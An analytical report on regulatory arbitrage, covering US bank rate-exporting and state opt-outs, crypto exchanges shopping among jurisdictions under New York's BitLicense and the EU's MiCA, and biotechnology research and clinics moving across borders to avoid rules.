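States have tried to stop these partnerships by arguing that the bank is not really the lender. Courts and regulators disagree about how to decide who is. Under a formal test, the lender is whoever is named as the lender in the contract or paid out the money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adopted such a test in 2020, and Congress repealed it the next year. The alternative is to ask who has the "predominant economic interest", meaning most of the profit and most of the risk that the borrower will not repay. Illinois included this test in a 2021 law that caps consumer loans at 36%.

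Suppose the Utah bank sells 95% of the $2,000 loan to the website's owner two days after making it. Under the formal test, the bank is the lender and the 100% interest rate is legal. Under the economic test, the website's owner is the lender because the owner has $1,900 at stake and the bank has $100. The owner is not a bank, so the cap in the borrower's state applies and the interest cannot exceed $411.

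The economic test better reflects what the partners actually do, but it is hard to enforce. Regulators need to see the private contract between the partners, who can respond by having the bank keep a larger share. Colorado sued two online lenders, Avant and Marlette, on a true-lender theory. The 2020 settlement let them and their partner banks continue under conditions that included a 36% ceiling on rates.

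### Colorado and Oregon opt out

In 2023 Colorado tried a different approach, which works even if the bank is the true lender. It opted out of rate exporting by state-chartered banks, which the 1980 Act allows a state to do for loans "made in" that state. Colorado announced that it would enforce its interest rate caps on out-of-state banks lending to its residents. Bank trade groups sued, and the case has largely been about what "made" means.

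The banks argue that only a lender makes a loan, so a loan from a Utah bank is made in Utah. A state that opted out would then restrict only the banks located there, which would not help a state worried about rates imported by out-of-state banks. Colorado argues that a loan is made wherever either party is. That reading has an awkward result too, because the opt-out does not cover national banks. A national bank could keep charging Coloradans its home state's rate, while a state-chartered competitor in the same home state could not.

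In 2024 a federal district court barred Colorado from enforcing its caps against the trade groups' member banks. A panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court, reversed that decision two to one in November 2025, reasoning that a completed loan needs a borrower as well as a lender. On April 2, 2026, the full court threw out the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case, which left the 2024 injunction in effect. The judges sounded sceptical of Colorado's position at the August 18 hearing, according to *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps* (Berry, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the injunction still applied.

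Oregon has done better so far. It opted out in April 2026, joining Colorado and Iowa, and three trade groups sued in June. Megaw (2026) reports in *Judge Lets Oregon Keep Enforcing Its 36% Loan Interest Cap* that on December 3, Judge Ann Aiken declined to block most of the law while the case continues. She blocked one clause, which applied the cap to loans that Oregon residents had travelled to another state to negotiate and sign, if the payments came from an Oregon bank account. This is almost the same trip Brennan imagined Minnesotans making to Nebraska. Aiken found serious questions about federal banking law, and Oregon could still lose. It is in a different appellate circuit from Colorado, so a Tenth Circuit ruling would not bind its courts.

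The opt-outs replace a home-state rule with a market-access rule, but only for state-chartered banks. Bills in Congress would reverse this by letting a state opt out only for banks it charters. If Colorado wins instead, online lenders could look for partners with national charters. The partner's type of charter would then let them avoid Colorado's interest limits, as its location used to.

### Mortgage lending without a bank

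*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of how much regulatory arbitrage can change an industry, though it concerns only arbitrage through legal form. It studies US mortgage companies that take no deposits and so escape many of the rules for banks. These companies' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

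The economists looked at four burdens on traditional banks in this period: higher capital requirements, less favourable treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier lending, and the transfer of some lenders to a different federal supervisor. Each burden affected some local markets more than others, depending on which banks operated there. In all four cases, banks cut back more where the burden was heavier, and mortgage companies took over part of the lost business. Using a model of the mortgage market, the economists attributed about 60% of the mortgage companies' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

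The local comparisons are good evidence that regulation pushed lending out of banks. The percentages are less certain because they depend on the model's assumptions about how borrowers choose a lender and what it costs each type of lender to operate.

None of this required anyone to move, and often no company changed its legal form either, because families that would have borrowed from a bank borrowed from a mortgage company instead. Regulatory arbitrage on this scale can happen without any firm announcing that it is leaving, so a legislature can easily miss it.

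### Whether borrowers were better off

Lenders defend rate exporting by arguing that a rate cap makes some people too risky to serve. In *Defending Credit in Oregon* (2026), the American Financial Services Association, one of the groups suing the state, predicts that the new law will take credit away from the people who would be hurt most by losing it.

There is decent evidence that exporting interest rates widened access to credit. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a company that had bought debt from a national bank could not rely on the bank's right to export rates, which cast doubt on many online loans in New York and Connecticut. *How Does Legal Enforceability Affect Consumer Lending?* (Honigsberg, Jackson and Squire, 2017) used data from three online lending platforms to compare those states with others, and found that riskier borrowers in the affected states got less credit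 after the ruling. *Entrepreneurial Finance, Credit Cards, and Race* (Chatterji and Seamans, 2012) found that more people became self-employed when states removed their card-rate ceilings following *Marquette*. The effect was especially strong for Black entrepreneurs, who faced discrimination when seeking other financing.

Ellis (1998), in a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation paper on consumer interest rate deregulation, linked the growth in card lending after *Marquette* to more unpaid debt and more personal bankruptcies. Competition did not reliably lower prices, either. Ausubel (1991), in *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market*, showed that card rates barely moved in the 1980s even when banks' borrowing costs fell. None of these four studies settles whether a $2,000 loan at 100% interest helps the borrower, because the online platforms in the 2017 study mostly charged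 far less, as did the card issuers.

The other part of the defence is that a national lender saves money by following one state's rate law instead of fifty. That is probably true, and it was part of Brennan's reasoning in 1978. But the saving comes from having a single limit, so lenders would also get it from a national cap like the 7% in the 1864 House bill, though they could no longer choose how high the limit is.

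## Crypto exchanges that moved between countries and licences

A crypto exchange is an online service through which customers buy, sell and store crypto-assets such as bitcoin. It needs no branches and can rent servers almost anywhere, so it can change countries more cheaply than Citibank could change states. Several exchanges moved in the 2010s, when some governments banned the business, others licensed it and many had no law on it. But moving helps an exchange only where the law depends on the exchange's location, and New York and the US federal government wrote rules that depend on where the customer is.

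### New York's licence and the exchanges that refused it

In June 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services introduced the BitLicense, the first US state licence designed for virtual-currency businesses. A licensed exchange had to hold as much capital as the department required, verify its customers' identities, test its defences against hackers every year and keep transaction records for seven years. It also needed written approval before launching a materially new product. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put the full cost of applying at about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time.

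The regulation covered any virtual-currency business "involving New York or a New York Resident", so it controlled access to the New York market wherever an exchange was based. An exchange that moved its office to New Jersey or operated from Hong Kong still needed a licence to serve someone in Brooklyn. It could lawfully avoid the rule only by turning New Yorkers away. Exchanges that already served the state could continue if they applied within 45 days, by early August.

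The New York Business Journal counted at least ten companies that withdrew instead. They included the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, and ShapeShift, which let people swap one crypto-asset for another without opening an account and objected to collecting their personal details. The licence almost certainly caused these withdrawals, because the companies blamed it, left around the deadline and went on serving customers elsewhere. Kraken said a licence would cost more than its New York business was worth.

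Other companies applied and waited. Circle received the first BitLicense in September 2015, Coinbase received one in January 2017, and Bitstamp received one in April 2019. The exchanges Gemini and itBit obtained trust-company charters under the state's banking law, which the department accepted in place of the licence. By mid-2018, three years after the rule began, the department had approved only nine companies.

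These delays made the transitional clause unexpectedly valuable, because applicants could keep operating until the department decided. Bittrex, a Seattle exchange, applied in August 2015 and served New Yorkers for more than three and a half years before the department refused it a licence. In its refusal letter, the department reported finding customer accounts under names such as "Elvis Presley" and "Donald Duck".

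After leaving New York, Kraken grew into one of the world's largest exchanges without the state's customers. In 2020 it received a new type of bank charter that Wyoming had created to attract crypto companies. Coinbase stayed in New York and became the largest exchange in the United States, but its licence put it under the supervision of New York's Department of Financial Services. In January 2023, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance after the department found a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions.

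New York's attorney general found that Bitfinex had continued to serve people in the state after announcing its departure. In 2021, Bitfinex and its affiliate Tether paid $18.5 million to settle her claims, which also concerned misleading statements about Tether's reserves. An exchange's announcement that it has left a market is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped doing business there.

### Binance and the headquarters that was nowhere

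Changpeng Zhao launched Binance in Shanghai in July 2017. That September, the Chinese government banned initial coin offerings and ordered exchanges to close, and Binance moved its base to Tokyo. Japan required exchanges to register before serving its residents, and in March 2018 its Financial Services Agency publicly warned Binance for operating without registration. Binance then announced a move to Malta, where the prime minister, Joseph Muscat, welcomed it on Twitter.

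Binance left China and Japan soon after the authorities there acted, so it is fairly clear that their actions were the cause. How much of the company ever moved to Malta is less clear. In February 2020, Malta's financial regulator said that it had not authorised Binance and did not supervise it. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, maintained that the company had no headquarters and said that its office was wherever he was sitting.

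The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, believed Binance did this deliberately to avoid regulation. Its March 2023 complaint quotes a message from Binance's compliance chief explaining that the main exchange had chosen not to "land" anywhere. A complaint gives only one side's allegations, but internal messages are better evidence of a company's motive than its press statements.

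Having no location protects a company from home-state rules, but the US Treasury's rules on money transmission apply to any business that transmits money wholly or in substantial part within the United States, "wherever located". Binance could have given up its American customers, as Kraken gave up New Yorkers. In 2019 it announced that it would block them, and a separate exchange opened to serve them. But Binance later admitted that it had kept many of its largest American customers on the main platform and helped some of them hide where they were. Losing their large trading volumes would have made the platform less attractive to everyone else.

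In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to charges that included running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violating US sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion that prosecutors calculated it had earned from American users. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, resigned as chief executive and served a four-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

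Binance's American customers brought it under US law, but a government also needs a way to enforce its law against a foreign company. Binance depended on those customers and on partners that US authorities already regulated. In February 2023, New York ordered one of these partners, Paxos (formerly itBit), to stop issuing a Binance-branded stablecoin, a token meant to keep a constant value, in this case one dollar. Because Paxos held a New York charter, the state could do this without establishing where Binance was.

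It is unclear whether Binance gained overall by avoiding a home regulator. It became the world's largest exchange during those years, and the profit from growing quickly outside the United States may have exceeded the penalty. Binance eventually accepted a home regulator in Abu Dhabi, whose international financial centre licensed its global platform in December 2025.

### One EU licence and 27 places to get it

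The EU's Markets in Crypto-AssetsRegulation (MiCA) combines the two kinds of rule. It is a market-access rule for exchanges outside the EU, so an exchange in Singapore needs an EU licence to seek customers there, though not to serve those who approach it entirely on their own initiative. Within the EU it is a home-state rule, because an exchange licensed by one member state's regulator can serve all 27 member states. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* calls this arrangement "passporting" and notes that it makes each national regulator a gatekeeper for the whole market.

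MiCA's main requirements are the same across the EU, so an exchange gains less by choosing among member states than US banks gained by choosing their home state. But it can still choose which regulator will examine its application. A new exchange that expects to earn €2 million a month in the EU would take in an extra €18 million by choosing a regulator that approved it in three months over one that took twelve. A regulator that asks fewer questions may also let the exchange put off expensive repairs to its systems.

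The exchange must have a registered office in an EU member state where it provides at least some of its services. It must also manage its business from within the EU and have at least one director who lives there. It can still put many of its staff and computers elsewhere.

National registers gave exchanges a reason to move even before MiCA. Estonia once licensed crypto companies easily, then raised its requirements in March 2022. By May 2023 nearly 400 licences had ended, about half of them at the companies' own request, and Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit counted 100 remaining companies. Lithuania's finance ministry linked rapid growth in its crypto sector to Estonia's stricter rules. Estonia's decline and Lithuania's growth would be expected if companies relocated, but many of these companies had little more than a registration, so few jobs may have moved.

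### The grace period for existing firms

Like the EU's AI Act, MiCA gives some existing businesses extra time. Companies that were lawfully providing crypto services before 30 December 2024 could continue without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026 or until a regulator granted or refused them one, whichever came first. Unlike New York's clause, MiCA's had a final date that applied even to companies still waiting for a decision, so none could keep operating on a pending application for as long as Bittrex did.

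Member states could shorten the grace period, or refuse it altogether, if they considered their earlier national rules less strict than MiCA. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, worried that companies would spend too long under weak national rules. It asked every state to allow no more than 12 months, according to Arthur Cox's *MiCA*. About half of them complied. The December 2025 version of ESMA's *List of grandfathering periods decided by Member States under Article 143* (2024) gives these periods:

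| Grace period | End | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Mid-2025 | Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia |
| 9 months | Autumn 2025 | Sweden |
| 12 months | End of 2025 | Austria, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| 18 months | 1 July 2026 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Romania, Spain |

Belgium and Portugal had not announced a grace period, and ESMA cautioned that some of the other states' periods were not yet national law. Several states also set a deadline for applying. Denmark gave the grace period only to companies that applied for a MiCA licence before 30 December 2024, while Italy gave its registered companies a further year to apply. Denmark's condition made it harder for companies to use the grace period just to delay deciding whether to comply.

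The grace period varied widely between states and, unlike the licence, did not extend across borders. ESMA's *Statement on MiCA transitional measures* (2024) explains that a company active in several states faced a different period in each. An exchange registered in Malta, where the period was 18 months, therefore could not use that period in the Netherlands, where it was six months.

Companies had only a moderate incentive to rush into business before the cut-off date, because the exemption was temporary and a company had to be providing services by then, not just registered. If complying with MiCA cost a small exchange €600,000 a year, starting before the cut-off would save it at most €900,000 in a state with the full 18-month exemption and €300,000 in a state with a six-month one. If some companies did rush, registrations should have clustered in late 2024, most of all in states with cheap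 registration and long exemptions.

The EU had more than 1,200 registered crypto companies, and fewer than one in five had a MiCA licence by May 2026, according to Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026). The low share could mean that many had registered only to gain time, but it could also reflect slow regulators, dormant companies, or groups that had registered in several countries and now needed only one licence. The available totals cannot show whether there was a late rush to register, because they count all the companies on the registers at one moment, including those that joined years earlier. Monthly registrations for each country would be needed to separate late registrations from older ones.

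Lakeman, Arizón and Pizeta (2025) report in *MiCA cliff edge risk in Spain mitigated as ESMA updates list* that Spain, which had granted few licences, lengthened its grace period from 12 months to 18, reducing the risk that companies would have to stop operating at the end of the year. The extension could have shown how companies respond when a government moves a deadline, but ESMA published it on 1 December, with only a month of the original period left. By then most companies would already have decided whether to apply, so even a detailed count of Spanish applications might show little response.

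### What happened as time ran out

ESMA offered no extra time despite the low number of licences. In December 2025, it told unlicensed companies that they should already have closed their services in states where the grace period had ended, and should prepare to close them elsewhere. According to ESMA's *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026), any company without a licence had to carry out its wind-down plan by 1 July 2026, which meant it had to stop trading and return or transfer its customers' assets. ESMA also told licensed companies to finish bringing existing EU customers under the new regime before that date.

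A week before the deadline, ESMA (2026) warned that even some significant exchanges might not have a licence in time. It told unlicensed companies to stop accepting new EU customers immediately and begin an orderly closure. Some large companies were therefore unwilling or unable to comply early, despite the fixed deadline.

Euronews's figures imply that at least 960 registered companies had no licence in May. Apart from late registrations, that is the most that could have closed because of the deadline, and the true number is probably far lower. Some would have received licences in June, and others may have had no customers or belonged to groups with a licence elsewhere. Companies that did close may have sold their business or given up rather than moved.

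### The Maltese licence that other regulators questioned

Malta had courted crypto companies since 2018, when it passed one of Europe's first laws for them, and it began issuing MiCA licences early. By 10 July 2025 its register listed four licensed companies, including the large exchanges OKX and Crypto.com, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator*. OKX received its licence in January, and in April Malta's anti-money-laundering agency fined OKX's European company $1.2 million for violations dating back to 2023.

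CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* cites a June 2025 Reuters report in which a senior regulatory official asked how a country as small as Malta could approve companies so quickly and still check them properly. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had already decided in April that a committee of officials from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators would review how the Malta Financial Services Authority had licensed one company. ESMA published the results on 10 July without naming the company.

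The committee found that the MFSA fully met expectations for its staff and resources, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for the authorisation, according to BusinessNow.mt. The MFSA had granted the licence while material issues remained unresolved, and the committee concluded that the process should have been longer and more thorough. It also could not see why the MFSA had not made the company fix key deficiencies first, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*. A regulator has the most power over an applicant before it grants the licence, because the applicant cannot begin serving the whole EU without it.

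These findings partly answer the unnamed official's question. The MFSA had enough qualified people, but in this case it gave them too little time or did not require the applicant to resolve the problems they found. Because the committee examined only one authorisation, its report does not establish that Malta was generally lenient or that any exchange chose it for that reason. Malta's earlier law resembled MiCA, and its supervisors may already have known some of the applicants, which could attract exchanges and shorten their applications without lowering standards.

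In its reply, the MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and emphasised that it was "largely meeting expectations". It promised to adopt the committee's recommendations but did not mention the lower grade for authorisation. To show that it supervised actively, it cited more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties, apparently for all the financial companies it oversees. That is less than €7,000 per enforcement action, though some actions probably carried no fine. The statement responded to criticism of a licensing decision, but it also advertised for more applicants. The MFSA's chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, hoped the review would give confidence to companies "considering licensing in Malta".

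With just over 0.1% of the EU's population, Malta has incentives similar to South Dakota's in the 1980s. But Malta cannot repeal MiCA's requirements, so it can only offer speed or leniency in applying them.

### The dispute over central supervision

In September 2025, the market regulators of France, Italy and Austria jointly complained that national authorities were applying MiCA very differently. They wanted ESMA to supervise the most significant crypto companies directly. The head of the French regulator said her agency might refuse to recognise licences from other states, though she compared this to using a nuclear weapon. Refusing would be legally difficult and would undermine the single licence that MiCA was meant to create. Malta opposed central supervision, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and reduce efficiency.

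Central supervision would remove the benefit of shopping for a regulator, because an exchange would face the same one wherever it registered. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed central supervision for all crypto companies licensed under MiCA, as part of a wider financial markets package. The European Central Bank welcomed a further proposal that would let ESMA require a national regulator to seek ESMA's opinion after a peer review or investigation had found serious failures.

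National governments have backed a narrower version. Under the position their finance ministers agreed on 9 October 2026, only the most significant cross-border companies would move to ESMA immediately (*EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Mulder (2026), in a lobbying firm's newsletter, *EU Friday*, puts the number at 10 to 15. He adds that a board of national regulators could pause most decisions by ESMA's new executive board, including decisions about those companies.

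The narrower version might still cover most customers, since large exchanges do much of the business. But smaller companies could still choose their regulator, and an exchange just below the threshold might have a reason to stay below it. In its Financial Stability Review of 18 November, the ECB again supported giving ESMA the power to license, supervise and punish crypto companies, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). On 7 December 2026, a European Parliament committee adopted a position that would expand ESMA's powers more than the governments' compromise would, by placing all EU clearing houses and central securities depositories under its supervision, according to Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l’Esma*. Until the Parliament and the governments agree on a final text, national regulators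 can keep granting licences valid throughout the EU.

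## Biotechnology research and clinics that crossed borders

A biotechnology laboratory is much harder to move than a crypto exchange because it needs specialized buildings, trained staff and usually a university nearby. But scientists can take a single experiment abroad for a month, and patients can fly to a clinic. Most moves in this field have been of this kind, and the company or university has stayed where it was.

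### An insulin experiment in a germ-warfare laboratory

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice a gene from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. In 1974 many agreed to postpone the most worrying experiments, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4.

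Several teams were then racing to make bacteria produce human insulin. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, explains that teams at Harvard and the University of California at San Francisco (UCSF) planned to copy the natural human gene. The guidelines allowed this only in a P4 laboratory, and most of those belonged to military biological-warfare centres. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took three colleagues to one such centre, Porton Down in England, for a month. Biogen, a new company he had helped found, paid for the trip.

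In *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, a Harvard Crimson report at the time, Chira (1978) attributed the journey to less stringent British regulations. That is probably only half right, because Gilbert's team gained access to a suitable building more than it escaped any precautions. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalled showering on the way in and out and having gas masks at hand. The UCSF case is closer to regulatory arbitrage, because the drug company Eli Lilly sent a researcher, Alex Ullrich, to its facility in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser.

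Neither trip worked. Ullrich's materials were contaminated on the way, and Gilbert's team discovered that it had isolated the rat insulin gene, which it had already cloned, because of a speck of rat DNA on its equipment.

The winner was Genentech, a small Californian company that built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying the natural one. The guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, so Genentech could do its cloning in a rented warehouse, and it had bacteria producing human insulin on August 24, 1978. Its choice of method had the same effect as arbitrage through legal form, though Genentech may not have chosen it to avoid the guidelines. Stern argues that the university scientists preferred the natural gene because it could teach them more about how genes work, whereas Genentech only needed a product.

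### Why Biogen chose the city with the strictest rules

Gilbert's own city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had meanwhile written stricter rules than the NIH. After Harvard proposed a P3 laboratory, the city council halted recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976 and asked a board of residents to study the risks. The board heard 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. A 1977 ordinance then made the NIH guidelines binding and banned P4 work. The National Library of Medicine notes that the ordinance also required safety training and put laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research.

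Scientists expected Cambridge to suffer because of its research rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the rules, quotes the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complaining that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. But in 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, though it could have gone elsewhere. The company's lawyer said there was "a degree of predictability" in dealing with the city (McKibben, 1980, *The Gene-Splicers Return*).

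Biogen's internal papers are better evidence than its statements to the city, because a company seeking a city's approval has reason to flatter it. Scheffler found that Biogen's American scientific advisers considered it vital to be close to MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. The company's finance chief acknowledged that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the country, but he had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville. Officials in Malden were already raising concerns, whereas he wrote that the battle had been fought in Cambridge.

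Biogen's later conduct also suggests that it valued settled rules. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. Biogen pointed this out and helped the city write a new one. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to an annual review of its permit, since the city could then shut down a site on which Biogen had spent millions. The council replaced the review with an annual inspection and passed the ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one. McKibben reports, however, that company officials had hinted they might leave, taking about 100 potential jobs, if the council made trouble.

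The closest available comparison is a second company, the Genetics Institute. It first tried Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the city began to consider a ban. The company then went to Boston, which also had no rules, and prompted the city to write some. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge, partly because its Boston site had no room for manufacturing.

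A town without a rule can therefore be riskier than a town with a strict one. Suppose that complying with Cambridge's rules costs a company $500,000. An unregulated town next door has no compliance costs, but there is a 20% chance it will ban the work after the company has built a $4 million laboratory. The expected loss there is $800,000, so the company is better off in Cambridge. Banks made similar judgements. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) quotes Scheffler saying that a bank making a construction loan cares about factory permits and sewer access ten years ahead, while investors seeking a discovery care less about them. Lenders and landlords later asked Cambridge's biohazards committee for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed recombinant DNA rules, and the industry's trade group had promoted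 a model ordinance based on Cambridge's.

Clear rules helped Cambridge win Biogen and the Genetics Institute from neighboring towns, but nothing in the companies' history suggests that the city's ordinance drew them to Massachusetts. They wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Californian companies did well by avoiding local rules. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville instead of Berkeley. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them.

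Cambridge's politicians had also changed their minds about the industry, which may have mattered as much as the text of the ordinance. The city had lost many manufacturing jobs, and a 1980 state law limited its property taxes. Alfred Vellucci, who had led the campaign against Harvard's laboratory as mayor, privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company to come.

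### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. American scientists could therefore avoid the restriction either by moving abroad or by finding another funder.

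Some scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen of UCSF, one of the best-known, decided to move to Britain before the policy was announced, citing political uncertainty. To find out whether such cases were typical, Aaron Levine surveyed American stem-cell scientists and other biomedical researchers for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). According to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as heads of other laboratories to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists came from California, compared with 11% of the offers to the other researchers. California's voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004.

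Levine counted job offers, which scientists can decline. Scientists in a fashionable field also get more offers regardless of the law. That might explain the ratio of 1.6, but it does less to explain the much larger difference for foreign jobs. A later survey, *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists*, found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem-cell scientists wanted to work. Actual moves seem to have been less common than the offers and preferences would suggest. An analysis of the addresses on stem-cell scientists' papers from 1998 to 2008 found that the major changes in law had only a minor effect on where they relocated.

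The effect on output was larger. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how many papers from the United States and elsewhere cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, all 16 published before the policy. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Research on it also began to grow quickly in 1998, but the policy did not cover it. This comparison let them separate the policy's effect from the general spread of science to other countries.

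For example, suppose American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year that build on the stem-cell work. After the policy, the Americans publish 60 for every 100 published abroad. If the ratio for RNA interference is still 100 to 100, the estimated shortfall is 40%. If that ratio has also fallen, to 80 for every 100, the estimated shortfall is 25%.

On this measure, American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 25 leading US universities lost about 33% on average and recovered almost completely, while other American institutions lost 46% and recovered only in part. Furman and colleagues attribute this to private money. Harvard's stem-cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues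 fell below the expected level only in 2001, so for some scientists a foreign partner was apparently a substitute for moving abroad.

The drop in 2001 came too early for the policy itself to have caused it. Bush announced the limits in August, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant applications on hold. If they are right, this uncertainty did nearly as much damage as the policy.

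Compared with research on adult and animal stem cells, American work on human embryonic stem cells fell behind only in 2002–03, which is a weaker result. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch between the two fields. But Americans who switched out of embryonic research would have raised US output in the other field and made the gap look larger. The smaller gap suggests that the policy also hurt related research, or that something else held back American stem-cell science as a whole.

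President Obama lifted the restriction on newer cell lines in 2009.

### A frozen embryo sent to Mexico

Medical treatments can cross borders more easily than laboratories can, because patients do most of the travelling. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. The boy's mother, who was from Jordan, carried a mutation in her mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Two of her children had died of the resulting disease. Zhang's team moved the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilised the donor's egg.

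The US Congress had blocked this procedure in December 2015. A clause in its annual spending law barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a trial that would alter an embryo in a way its descendants could inherit. Zhang said he had gone to Mexico because it had no rules, but two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, argued that the procedure had probably broken Mexican research regulations. Zhang's team had prepared the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico only for transfer to the mother, according to the team's 2017 paper in *Reproductive BioMedicine Online*.

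The case involved one patient and one child. The boy seemed healthy as an infant, and about 2% to 9% of the mitochondrial DNA in the tissues the team tested came from his mother. But his parents declined further tests unless there was a medical need. Follow-up matters because the mother's share can rise. In a Greek trial that used the same technique to treat infertility, it reached 30% to 60% in one of six children. That child was not at risk because the mother did not carry a harmful mutation.

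In August 2017, the FDA told Zhang that he could not lawfully perform the procedure in the United States or export the embryos, and objected to his marketing it. Congress has kept renewing the ban, and American clinics still could not offer the treatment in 2026. Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, and a regulator approves each patient. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that seven women had given birth to eight healthy babies. Britain's patients waited much longer than Zhang's, but their doctors are following the children's development.

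### Gene therapy in a Honduran business zone

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own commercial law. A company there that carries insurance can choose which of several dozen countries' regulations to follow, or propose its own, without relocating.

Minicircle, a start-up from Texas, has sold a gene therapy in the zone for about $25,000. The injected DNA makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth, and the company markets the treatment as a way to slow ageing. In the United States, Minicircle would have needed the FDA's permission to test the therapy on people and its approval to sell it. Customers had to travel to Honduras for the injections, but the rest of the business did not have to move there.

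The company has not published how many customers it has treated. The best known is Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur who spends heavily on trying not to age. The company has reported results from about 40 people, without a placebo group. A study of that size would probably miss a serious side effect that affected one patient in a hundred, since there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 would have it. It would also miss harms that take years to appear.

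The zone's legal position is weak. Honduras repealed the law that authorized it in 2022, and in September 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional. Próspera continued to operate, arguing that an investment treaty protected it. It is seeking almost $11 billion from Honduras in international arbitration. Nasry Asfura, whose party created the zones, became president in January 2026. His presidency helps Próspera politically but does not by itself undo the court's ruling. A company that builds a clinic there accepts the kind of uncertainty that Biogen went to Cambridge to avoid.

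### Montana's experimental treatment centres

Since 2018, a federal "right to try" law has let Americans with life-threatening illnesses take some unapproved drugs if they have run out of approved options. In 2023, Montana extended this to patients with any condition. A second Montana law, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in May 2025, lets the state license clinics as experimental treatment centres. These centres can sell a drug made in Montana once it has completed a phase 1 trial, the first and smallest stage of human testing. They must spend 2% of their profits on access for Montana residents, which suggests legislators expected many customers from elsewhere.

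No results from patients treated under the 2025 law appear to have been published, so the safety evidence for each drug comes mainly from its phase 1 trial. These trials often involve a few dozen people and are not designed to show whether a drug works. According to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, drugs that entered phase 2 between 2011 and 2020 had only about a 15% chance of reaching the market. Many failed because they did not work well enough, and some because companies lost interest, so failure did not always mean a drug was dangerous.

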